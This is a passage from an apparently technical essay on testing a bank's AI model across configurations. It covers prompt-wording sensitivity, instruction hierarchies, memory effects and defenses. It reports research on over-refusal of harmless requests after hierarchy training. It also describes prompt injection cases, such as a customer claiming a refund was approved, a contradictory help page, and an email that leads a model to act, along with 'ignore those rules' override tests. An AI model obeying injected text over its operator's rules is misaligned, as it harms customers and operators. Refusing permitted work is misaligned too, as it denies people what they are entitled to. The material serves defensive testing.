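Klerings and colleagues reworded users' requests. The bank can't control how its customers phrase things, but it writes its own instructions, and rewording those often changes the size of an effect more than its direction. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that all four paraphrases of an instruction to consider multiple approaches made coding agents reason more, in all three models tested. But the average increase ranged from 3.0 times for the concise version to 6.7 times for the wordy one.

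Rewording the instructions barely changed other behavior. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses instructions at five levels, from prohibitive to permissive, and rewords each level twice. Under the three sets of wordings, the effect of moving up a level was 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 in a bargaining task, and 0.034, 0.031 and 0.029 in a sales task. The ranking of the models didn't change. The researchers had registered the check in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a flattering comparison.

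In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of wording and meaning more directly. They asked models whether to attend first to a person or animal in little danger or to an object about to be damaged. Inserting a rule that people or animals come before property into a model's reasoning raised the share of choices for the person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points in four models. When three Qwen models had written such rules themselves, neutralizing the rules lowered the share by roughly 10 to 15 points, but paraphrasing them did not. Rewording 262 of the questions produced no reliable average shift in any of four models, but for one of them the 95% interval ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so the test could have missed a large effect.

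*IH-Benchmark* (2026), which includes tests of whether models keep to a system prompt when a user asks for the opposite, offers contrary evidence. Average compliance was 78.3% with a simple version of each constraint, 93.2% with a stricter version and 85.0% with the strictest. Between the stricter and strictest versions, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. The three versions differ in emphasis as well as wording, but the bank's table would list all of them as "on", and a cautious operator would probably choose the strictest.

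Rewording an instruction can also change one behavior while leaving others the same. In a pilot with two small models, *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports that agents kept their main habits, such as exploring their environment and using all their turns, under every rewording. Yet one model went from probing the limits of its environment in about three turns per run to almost none. In one scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated a need for an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. These figures are rough, with ten runs per wording, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a change from none to all. The bank might likewise find that two versions of a rule produce equally polite replies but different numbers of mistaken transfers.

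### When nothing changes

A flat result can also mean an instruction has no effect. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had models play a teacher who watches a student's reasoning appear in small pieces and decides whether to step in. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 100% of the code-debugging problems, after about 50 characters. When the prompt added "Only intervene if truly necessary", it still stepped in on 100%, after about 51 characters. A third prompt, which asked the teacher to help the student reason independently, produced the same result.

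Teo and colleagues present this as evidence that their findings don't depend on wording, and for their purpose it is. But the three prompts differ in meaning, and the model behaved as if they didn't, so the equivalence class was too large instead of too small. If the bank's confirmation rule works like this, "on" and "off" are in effect the same value, and a row with C switched on doesn't test an assistant that asks before it acts. A check with paraphrases should therefore also include a change of meaning that ought to alter the behavior. If neither the paraphrases nor the change of meaning makes a difference, the instruction is weak.

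### Order and format

Evidence on whether the order of instructions matters is mixed, but the better-controlled results mostly suggest it has little effect. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues in which order changed performance by up to 25%. In the paper's own experiments, which shuffled the instructions at random, an instruction's position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models followed it.

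In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told a coding agent to start every function with a particular comment and tested this instruction at five positions in a 250-line file. Compliance stayed between 61.8% and 67.7%, which rules out position effects larger than about six points. A contradictory instruction in a second file made no detectable difference either. Compliance varied much more by coding task, from 45.1% to 84.4%. However, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that Claude and Gemini models complied more with constraints later in a list. McMillan's position results also cover only a single instruction, so they don't rule out interference between two particular rules when one directly follows the other.

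Parts of a prompt that look cosmetic can matter more than its sentences. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models that played different personas. They wrote five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt and ran all 625 combinations. In most models, changing the task instruction or the labels of the answer options, for example from numbers to letters, shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. Even in the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, these changes affected the answers to some questions more than the choice of persona did. A bank that fixes the sentences of its prompt but lets each team choose the headings and bullet points still allows part of the prompt to vary.

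### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Wording appeared to matter more in earlier reports than in most of these results. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as spacing, capital letters and separators (cited in Sadrieh, 2026, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*). *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this sensitivity to crude scoring. When the score was based on the probabilities of the answer options, one model's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a second language model judged whether each answer was correct.

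A judge model's verdicts can also depend on how its prompt is worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two equivalent prompts for a judge model, and the majority verdict changed on several of ten questions. But Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the answers. Only 73% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates, and only 52% did in a set of hard science questions, even though the models always picked their most probable token. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while a quarter of the individual answers depend on the template.

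Sadrieh measured this in four models and found that the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability in individual results. Each wording helped with some examples and hurt with others. For the bank, this means that paraphrasing an instruction may barely change the rate over 200 conversations but still change the results of individual ones. A steady rate is therefore little reassurance if a single mistaken transfer counts as a failure.

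In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the newest models. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, all easy for people, and gave each question six times to 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each averaged only 85.8%.

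If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, 16 correct answers in a row would happen only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because each model tends to fail particular questions repeatedly. Errors cluster much less by family. In the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, and in most families with any errors, only one of the four questions had them. In one spatial-reasoning family, passing three of the variants would have been very little evidence about the fourth, which 15 of the 18 models failed. That variant had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together had 11.

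This benchmark somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Kelly and colleagues kept only variants that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly. More than half of the questions also include an image, and a variant may change names or layout and have a different answer. Variants of a question are therefore less closely related than two versions of one instruction.

### Newer models

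Sensitivity to wording seems to be falling for questions with a right answer. The share of families with all 16 answers right rose from 83.4% in GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% in GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% in Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% in Fable 5.2. Much of this probably comes from making fewer errors overall, since a model that rarely fails can't vary much between wordings. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found that fine-tuning and larger size both reduced sensitivity.

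Refusal doesn't clearly follow this trend. In three of the eight families that Klerings and colleagues tested, the larger model had the larger gap between commands and the worst form. Neither their models nor the two in *Read and Ignore* were frontier models, so the size of these effects in current products is uncertain, though the stable results on manipulation come from frontier models. An operator has more reason to trust a new model's factual answers under rewording than its decisions about when to refuse, ask or act.

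### Fixing, sampling or averaging the wording

The bank can avoid most of the problem by freezing the text. It approves one sentence for each instruction and one description for each tool, fixes their order and formatting, and has a program assemble every system prompt from these parts. A company that sells the same assistant to many banks can offer them switches instead of a text box. The bank then has 1,024 configurations again and no longer has to assume that results for one wording hold for others. But the results apply only to those exact texts, so the bank must test again whenever it edits a sentence. Operators also can no longer write their own rules, which is much of the reason to configure a model in words.

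If the wording has to stay open, the tester can sample it from a defined source, since nobody can draw at random from everything a person might write. For example, Li and colleagues had one model paraphrase 285 questions. Two other models checked that each version kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the words, and 262 passed both checks. Covering arrays built from synonyms are more systematic, but someone still has to choose the synonyms.

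If the tester draws n wordings independently from such a source and none fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the share of failing wordings in that source is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 45% for five wordings, and getting it below 5% takes 59 wordings. *AfriSyCo* (2026) shows why a few wordings are weak evidence. The effect of assertive phrasing on models' answers was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points under three families of prompts, and the researchers decline to generalize from these to prompts they haven't tried. A larger sample supports a claim about paraphrases from its source, but not about the wordings that a hurried product manager or an attacker would choose.

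The third option is to treat wording as noise and average over it, as *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) recommends after comparing six templates on 36 models. This suits a tester who wants to know a setting's general effect, such as whether permission to discuss investments makes the assistant refuse more often. With only one wording per value, the tester can easily mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of the setting. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that when models simulated participants in psychology studies, scores varied by 1.3 to 13.3 points across three equivalent wordings and by 3.2 to 24.4 points across substantively different designs.

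Repeating the same wording doesn't help with this. With m wordings and n runs of each, the variance of the average is

σ_w²/m + σ_r²/(mn)

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and σ_r the standard deviation between runs of one wording. More runs shrink only the second term. If wordings differ by a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over five of them has a standard error of at least 4.5 points, however many runs the bank pays for. In a gene-ranking task, *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes prompts that each gave highly stable results over repeated runs, while two similar prompts could produce lists with hardly any genes in common.

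An average across wordings also may not match the deployed assistant, because the bank will use only one wording. If the failure rate is 2% under each of four wordings and 42% under a fifth, the average is 10%, which is wrong for all five. Small shifts from ten separate instructions may also add up. A tester who averages should therefore report the worst wording's result alongside the mean, and separately test the wording the bank intends to deploy.

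## Separating the configuration from the input

Freezing the system prompt holds constant only the text that the bank writes. The model also receives what customers type, the help pages it finds and the account records it looks up. Any of these can contain a sentence that works like an instruction.

Ordinary software mostly avoids this problem because different code handles configuration and input. A web server reads its memory limit from a file, and the code that handles visitors' requests can't change that limit, so a tester can keep the file constant and vary the requests.

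### One sequence of tokens

The software around a language model keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, explains how a formatting rule called a chat template turns this list into a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark the roles. For a customer who asks the bank's assistant about a fee, it works roughly like this:

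1. The bank's program writes the system prompt behind a marker for its role. Descriptions of the tools go in as text too.
2. If the assistant keeps notes from earlier conversations, the program adds them to the system prompt or inserts them as a message that the customer doesn't see.
3. The customer's question follows, behind a marker for the user role.
4. The template adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the network continues the text from there.
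5. If the continuation is a request to search the help pages, the program runs the search and appends the result behind a marker for the tool role.
6. The network continues the whole sequence and writes the reply.

The markers are tokens, and they work because the model saw them in training. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that were built from the same base model but use different markers. Either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it.

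Careful software can keep the labels accurate, because each marker has its own number in the model's vocabulary and the software can prevent anything a customer types from turning into that number. But a label only gives the network information about where the text came from. Nothing in the computation stops text marked as user or tool input from affecting the reply as a system instruction would. Some templates don't even provide the label. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that Gemma-3-27B's template has no system role and puts the operator's text into the user's turn.

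### The comparison with databases

Conventional software has had a similar problem. Websites used to build database commands by pasting a visitor's text into SQL code, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could make the database run it. Security engineers call this SQL injection. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

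Prompt injection, in which outside text gets a model to act against the developer's instructions, is the corresponding problem in language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns developers not to expect a similar remedy. A database engine handles commands differently from values, whereas a language model only ever predicts the next token. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

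The argument shows that nothing in the design guarantees the separation. Training might still make violations very rare, but finding out requires measuring how often they occur.

Separation is also difficult because the assistant is supposed to act on some of the text it receives. A surname in a database query is always a value, but when a customer writes "please block my card", the assistant should follow the instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that a message isn't inherently an instruction or data. Its example is an email returned by a tool, which can be plain information in one context and imply a request to share confidential project details in another. Complete separation would therefore protect the assistant but also prevent it from acting on customers' requests.

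### Columns missing from the table

Suppose the bank adds an eleventh setting, K, for whether the assistant may refund account fees. The refund tool stays connected because other products use it, so "refunds: off" is only a sentence in the system prompt. A customer then writes that someone at the branch has already approved a refund, or the help search returns a page saying that branch staff may refund one fee per customer per year. Nobody is attacking the bank, but the assistant now has a second piece of text about refunds. After reading the staff page, it may behave as if the setting were "on, once a year".

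*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi et al., 2024) shows a small model making this kind of mistake. The system prompt told the model to summarize emails and never act on requests inside them. When a harmless email about a team event asked for a reply to confirm receipt, the model tried to send one.

Let c be the configuration in the tester's table and x be everything else in the token sequence. The assistant's behavior depends on an effective configuration c* = g(c, x), where g represents how the network processes both. A pairwise array covers every pair of values in c, but does not guarantee the same coverage of c*.

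| Text in the sequence | Who writes it | What the bank's table records |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own instructions | the model's developer | nothing |
| System prompt | the bank | settings C to F, H to K |
| Notes from earlier conversations | software, based on what the customer said | nothing |
| Customer's message | the customer | nothing |
| Help pages | various bank departments | whether search is on (G) |
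| Payment references in account records | anyone who sends the customer money | whether lookup is on (A) |

The first row is there because the bank may not have the highest-ranking text. OpenAI (2025) ranks five roles in the message format of its gpt-oss models, in this order: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call such layers a "prompt stack" and note that the parties who write them can't fully see each other's constraints. They also reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about whether such instructions control behavior at all.

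The bank runs the same 200 conversations under every row of the array, so it tests each conversation with every pair of settings. If one conversation includes a claim that the branch approved a refund, the bank has tested that claim with refunds off and every other setting tried both on and off. The plan does not test texts that appear in none of the 200 conversations.

The tester can also add column L for a customer who claims to have permission, M for a retrieved page that contradicts the system prompt, and N for a stored note that contradicts it. This takes almost no extra work, since seven tests cover every pair for up to 15 on/off settings. But "on" in column M stands for every contradictory page that anyone might write. This is the problem of wordings again, except that the bank no longer chooses the wording. In real use, other people also determine whether M is on, so if the tests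 show that the assistant fails when K is off and M is on, the bank can't avoid that combination by leaving M off.

### A stored sentence as a setting

Memory is the easiest of these columns to study, because an experimenter can change one stored sentence and keep the rest of the sequence fixed. Hagar (2026) did this in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* with six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Before each question, Hagar's software inserted one of nine short memories as a hidden message in the user role, or no memory at all. Ten repetitions of each combination made 3,000 trials.

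A memory that the user likes to read a particular publisher raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points, depending on whether the publisher leaned left, center or right. A memory that the user keeps a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the memory's content mattered, not just its presence. None of the memories came with instructions about how to use them.

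A reader may want answers that follow their taste in newspapers, but another memory had a more worrying effect. It described a user who distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article, and the changes in the other two Claude models were not statistically significant. In testing terms, this is an interaction between the memory and the choice of model, and a table without a column for memory can't show it.

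A bank's assistant might reasonably store a note that a customer dislikes extra questions, but that note works against setting C, which requires the assistant to ask for confirmation before it acts. Memory can also reach the assistant by several routes. Hagar lists the system prompt, hidden messages, a memory tool and files in the agent's workspace, and switched off the automatic loading of such files to keep stray text out of the experiment. A tester who overlooks one of these routes may run two rows of the array with different memories and wrongly attribute the difference in results to the settings.

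### How reliably models rank instructions

Developers mainly respond by training models to prioritize instructions by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, proposes that system messages take precedence over user messages, and user messages over text from third parties. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen instructions that conflicted with a higher level, or to refuse if it couldn't continue. They also split requests with compatible instructions, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the levels and trained the model to follow every part. Defense against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, but the model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

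A model can score better without having learned to use the labels. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data built along the same lines and gave it a system prompt with rules about what to refuse. They then added a sentence telling it to ignore those rules, either in the user's message or in the system prompt itself. A model that uses the labels should treat the two cases differently, because the operator is entitled to lift its own rules. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time in the first case and 99.2% in the second, while the original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, so it was more sensitive to the source. The training had apparently taught the model to reject this kind of sentence regardless of who wrote it.

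Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small Llama model had also taught it to treat whatever came first in the text as the privileged instruction. Putting a few general sentences before the main instruction cut its success rate in one test from 100% to below 50%. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report more generally that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label.

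Zverev and colleagues measure separation directly. They insert an unrelated request into a task, such as asking what a group of crows is called while the model classifies the tone of a product review. The word "murder" in the answer reveals that the model carried out the request. Each request appears once among the instructions, where the model should act on it, and once in the data, where it should not. The score is

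separation = (requests carried out only among the instructions) / (requests carried out among the instructions)

Nine models from 2024 or earlier scored between 13% and 73%. The test puts them at a slight disadvantage because it places the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. A prompt that explained which part was data raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then carried out 50.0% of the requests they should have, down from 67.8%.

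*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests direct conflicts between instructions. It gave 13 models nine tasks in three versions: with all instructions in one user message, with the same instructions spread over several roles, and with a lower-ranking instruction that contradicted a higher-ranking one. GPT-4o scored 91.9, 91.0 and 70.0, respectively. Llama-3.1-70B scored 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0, so it lost 13.5 points when the instructions were spread over several roles, even without a conflict.

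Balp-Straffon and colleagues separated the effect of the system label from the effect of an instruction's position. They gave eight open models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. The models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time when the instructions conflicted, but all of them followed the same instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. Compared with a control that put both instructions in the user's message, the system label raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B. On these tasks, a bank using that Llama model for its assistant would have gotten better compliance by putting its rules in the user's message.

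Balp-Straffon and colleagues also added a fixed set of numbers to Llama's internal activations for four of the conflicts. This raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. Deference to the operator therefore seems to be adjustable, as the readiness to refuse is. The instructions they tested concerned only format and style, so the rates may differ for rules about money.

*IH-Benchmark* is the broadest recent measurement, covering 32 model configurations. The table shows how often, in percent, some of them followed the higher-ranking instruction.

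| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

In practice, the best models come close to separating the configuration from the input. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in five runs of 1,824 scenarios with conflicting tool results. However, the scenarios come from fixed templates, and nobody rewrote a text after it failed. The table also shows that results for one kind of conflict don't carry over to another. Grok 4.20 almost matches Claude when the user contradicts the system prompt but falls far behind when a tool result does.

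How often models resist intruding text also depends on what it contains. Across the 32 configurations, they resisted instructions to disclose information 80.3% of the time, but instructions to change the language, format or wording of the reply only 49.8% of the time. A web page may therefore override the bank's settings for persona and reply length more easily than its rules about customer data.

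Automatic grading of such conflicts needs care. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that most judge models did significantly worse than random guessing on examples drawn mainly from conflicts between system and user, because they preferred replies that obeyed the user. A precise rubric seems to help. The judge in *IH-Benchmark* graded against detailed written criteria and agreed with people on all 300 replies checked. For the refund rule, the bank can avoid using a judge model by having a program look for a call to the refund tool.

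### Which defenses restore a boundary

Training and warnings in the prompt both reduce how often outside text overrides the configuration. In *IH-Benchmark*, a detailed warning about instructions in tool results raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed near 5%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier published training recipes had stopped at three or four levels, fewer than the six kinds of text in the bank's sequence. Even a perfect ranking would only settle conflicts, so it wouldn't determine what the assistant should do with a stored preference that changes its behavior without contradicting any rule.

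A clearer format gives the network better information but doesn't force it to use that information. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the numbers that represent each token depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Each token then carries its own label, so the model doesn't have to infer the source from a marker many pages earlier. But the later layers still mix all the tokens, and training still determines how much the label affects the model's behavior.

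Software can enforce some rules on the output. OpenAI's guide explains that describing the required format in the prompt influences the model but doesn't guarantee that it complies. To guarantee the format, the developer has to block tokens that would break it while the model is writing. The bank could use this method to restrict the assistant to a fixed list of actions. Text couldn't add an action to the list, but it could still affect which one the model chooses.

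Permissions outside the model do restore the boundary for actions. If the bank disconnects the refund tool, or the refund server rejects every request from this assistant, the tester can again treat "refunds: off" as an ordinary software setting. A written ban is less reliable. In *IH-Benchmark*, models told to call no tools complied in only 53.2% of conflicts with a user. Even without the refund tool, the assistant may tell a customer that a refund is on its way, so external permissions don't guarantee accurate replies.

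Disconnecting a tool is harder when the assistant needs it for legitimate work. David C recommends a rule from a public exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Once the bank's assistant has read a payment reference from a stranger, it would lose the ability to transfer money for the rest of that task. Ordinary code can enforce this rule because it can track what the model has read. But the rule also blocks some legitimate requests. A customer who asks the assistant to pay back whoever sent the last transfer needs it to read the record and then move money. For such cases, the bank's own program can show the customer the recipient and the amount and wait for a click, which also takes setting C out of the prompt.

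The bank can remove some columns by controlling which text reaches the assistant. If the help search covers only pages for customers, the assistant never sees the page for branch staff, and without stored notes, column N is always off. But customers must be free to write what they like. Settings such as the persona (D), investment products (F), occupations (H) and other topics (I) are still sentences that a customer's message can contradict. The bank therefore has to include such messages in its test conversations and estimate how often the assistant fails to follow each instruction.

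## Choosing how many settings to test together

Even if the bank keeps its wordings fixed and controls most of the text that reaches the assistant, it still has to choose between covering every pair of settings, which takes six tests, and covering every triple, which takes 13. It can't make that choice for written instructions from the failure records of conventional software, so it has to look at experiments on how the effects of several instructions combine.

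Those experiments use "interaction" in the statistical sense, in which two settings interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Fault testers use the word for a combination of values that triggers a failure. An assistant can fail because of many settings at once even though no two of them interact in the statistical sense.

### The scale on which effects add

Suppose the assistant needlessly refuses 5% of requests when settings E (short replies) and I (banking topics only) are both off, and 10% when only one is on. If the settings don't interact, adding their 5-point increases gives an expected refusal rate of 15% with both on.

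The usual alternative is to add log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. A refusal rate of 5% corresponds to −2.94 and one of 10% to −2.20, so each setting adds about 0.75. Both together give −1.45, or a refusal rate of 19%. If the bank measures 19%, the settings interact by four percentage points on the probability scale but do not interact in log-odds.

For any scale g, the interaction between two on/off settings is

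g(p₁₁) − g(p₁₀) − g(p₀₁) + g(p₀₀)

where p₁₀ is the probability with only the first setting on, and so on. The effects are additive on that scale if the result is zero. Conventions differ, so published sizes aren't always comparable. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trials that test several treatments at once, defines the interaction as half of this difference.

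Some estimates implicitly use a third scale, the logarithm of the success rate. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) considers how to predict whether a model will follow several instructions at once. Its simplest estimate multiplies the success rates for the individual instructions, which is the same as adding their logarithms. If a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, the estimate for all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The paper also uses logistic regression, which adds effects in log-odds.

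Adding effects in log-odds can't push a probability below 0% or above 100%. For example, adding 0.75 turns 0.1% into 0.2%, 5% into 10%, and 50% into 68%. Log-odds also suit language models because the network gives each possible next token a score, and the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores. That makes log-odds a sensible scale to try first, but the network computes the scores in a complicated way, so only experiments can show whether the effects of instructions add up on this scale.

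### Twenty small effects

Suppose a larger bank has 20 on/off settings, and one value of each slightly raises the chance of an unauthorized transfer. The harmful value may be "on" for short replies and "off" for the confirmation rule. With every setting at its harmless value, the log-odds of an unauthorized transfer are −8, and each harmful value adds 0.5.

| Harmful values | Log-odds | Failure rate |
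|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 2 | −7 | 0.09% |
| 3 | −6.5 | 0.15% |
| 7 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| 10 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 11 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 2 | 88% |

Each harmful value adds 0.5 to the log-odds of failure whatever the other settings are, so no two settings interact on that scale. Yet no small group of settings is responsible for the failures. With any two harmful values alone, the failure rate stays below one in a thousand, but with all 20 it reaches 88%.

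As with needless refusals, the limit the bank sets determines what counts as a trigger. Three harmful values are enough to exceed a limit of 0.1%, so an array of strength 3 would contain every trigger. The smallest trigger has seven values with a limit of 1% and eleven with a limit of 5%. An array of strength 11 needs at least 2^11 = 2,048 tests. A strict limit therefore allows a weaker array, but the bank has to measure very low failure rates in each test.

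Eight tests are enough to cover every pair of 20 on/off settings. But there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 configurations, and only one has all 20 harmful values. If each harmful value is equally likely to be "on" or "off" and the bank doesn't know which, the chance that its eight tests include this configuration is about 1 in 131,000. The chance that any of them has at least 16 harmful values, the number needed for a 50% failure rate, is below 5%. The bank's original six-test table begins with every setting on, but a similar row would expose the problem here only if "on" were the harmful value of every setting.

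The eight tests would show some failures, since a row with ten harmful values fails 4.7% of the time. They would give the bank a fair idea of how a typical configuration behaves but would be a poor guide to the worst ones. The worst configurations may also be more common in use than in a random draw, because operators choose settings for a purpose. An operator that wants a brisk assistant may shorten the replies, drop the confirmation step and take customers at their word, and all three choices could make failures more likely.

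### Irrelevant text that changes answers

Real models can behave much like this example. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) put irrelevant text before a question with two possible answers. The text was a list of ten animals, a 20-sentence story about a walk (worded in various ways), the same story with typos, or a block of technical metadata. The questions were whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater harms, and whether the model is conscious.

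They tested all 12 pairings of text and question on 16 open models that answered without reasoning first. For each pairing and model, they measured the answers to 12,000 random versions of the text. They then fitted an additive model, in which each choice, such as a particular animal in a particular position, adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of one answer. On versions not used in the fit, the additive model explained a median of about 75% of the variation, ranging from roughly 30% to 99%.

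The individual effects were weak, but together they could reverse an answer. Qwen3-8B answered "no" to the question about harm with 94% probability after one version of an unrelated six-sentence story, and "yes" with 99.93% probability after another version of the same story. Across models and questions, the gap between the most extreme versions Boix-Adsera and Tessler found averaged about ten times the standard deviation among random versions. If random versions follow a bell curve and the extremes lie five standard deviations to either side of the average, about one random version in 3.5 million would be that extreme in a given direction.

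To see whether a few strong choices were responsible, Boix-Adsera and Tessler calculated an effective number of contributing places in the text:

L_eff = (Σgᵢ)² / Σgᵢ²

where gᵢ is the share of the predicted gap that comes from place i. If 20 places contribute equally, the result is 20, and if only one contributes, it is 1. In one example with reworded sentences it was 17.6 of 20, in one with typing errors 16.9 of 20, and in one with animals 9.3 of 10. Metadata behaved differently. One example had an effective number of only 4.0 out of 12, because a field for the request's priority accounted for much of the effect. A pairwise array would be much better at exposing that field than at exposing 17 sentences that each contribute a little.

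A smaller experiment separated the effects by order, meaning the number of choices that have to act together. Boix-Adsera and Tessler made lists with ten places and two possible animals for each place, which gives 1,024 lists, the same as the number of configurations in the bank. They measured every list rather than a sample, and repeated this with 16 different sets of animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, single animals explained 87.3% of the variance in log-odds, and adding pairs raised this to 96.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, single animals and pairs together explained 95.2%. Rewording the sentence around a list shifted the overall preference but hardly changed the effects of individual animals.

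The phenomenon also occurs in commercial models that reason before answering. Changing the irrelevant text raised the share of "yes" answers to the question about harm from 31% to 87% in GPT-5.6 Terra. It also raised the share of answers in which Gemini 3 Flash chose 5 from 1% to 99%, and the share in which Claude Sonnet 5 said that it is conscious from 0% to 100%. Each figure comes from 100 new runs. Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose pairings in which the model's answer wasn't already nearly certain, so these cases show that such shifts are possible, but not that they are usual.

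None of this tested safety instructions. A model has little basis for choosing 5 over 7, but training may make its behavior much harder to change when a customer asks for somebody else's account data. The choices were also irrelevant to the question, whereas the bank's instructions have meanings that can support or contradict one another. Even when behavior is hard to change, though, the effects of settings could still add up in the same way. When a model's answer was close to certain, irrelevant text could still shift the log-odds considerably without changing the usual answer. No ordinary test would detect a shift in log-odds from −12 to −8 for the bank's assistant, but it would bring the assistant to the starting point of the example with 20 settings.

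### Format, persona and urgency

Interactions are easier to find when the instructions compete for the model's attention during a demanding task. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems under 27 prompts. The prompts combined three output formats (free, JSON or XML), three personas (none, a developer or a senior expert) and three levels of urgency (none, moderate or a production emergency). Each model attempted each problem once per prompt.

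For the eight combinations that include all three kinds of constraint, Jadhav and colleagues predicted the share of solved problems by adding the constraints' individual effects. The residual is the actual share minus this prediction, in percentage points.

| Model | Solved without constraints | Average residual | Combinations more than 2 points below prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | −7.6 | 8 of 8 |
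| GPT-4o | 79.3% | −4.2 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | +1.7 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | +1.3 | 2 of 8 |

The fifth model, o3-mini, was left out because adding up the effects of its constraints would predict an impossible score. It solved 59.8% of the problems without constraints, and single constraints raised this by 20 to 30 points each, so adding three of these gains would predict that it solves about 120% or more.

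The largest residual came from GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The prediction was 85.4%, but the model solved 73.2%, almost the same as with no constraints. The combination therefore canceled the gains that JSON and urgency had each produced alone. Adding the effects in log-odds instead would give a similar prediction, 84.8%, because the rates are far from 0 and 100%.

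Jadhav and colleagues call the residual a three-way interaction, but it also contains the interactions between pairs. If A, B and C stand for format, persona and urgency, it equals

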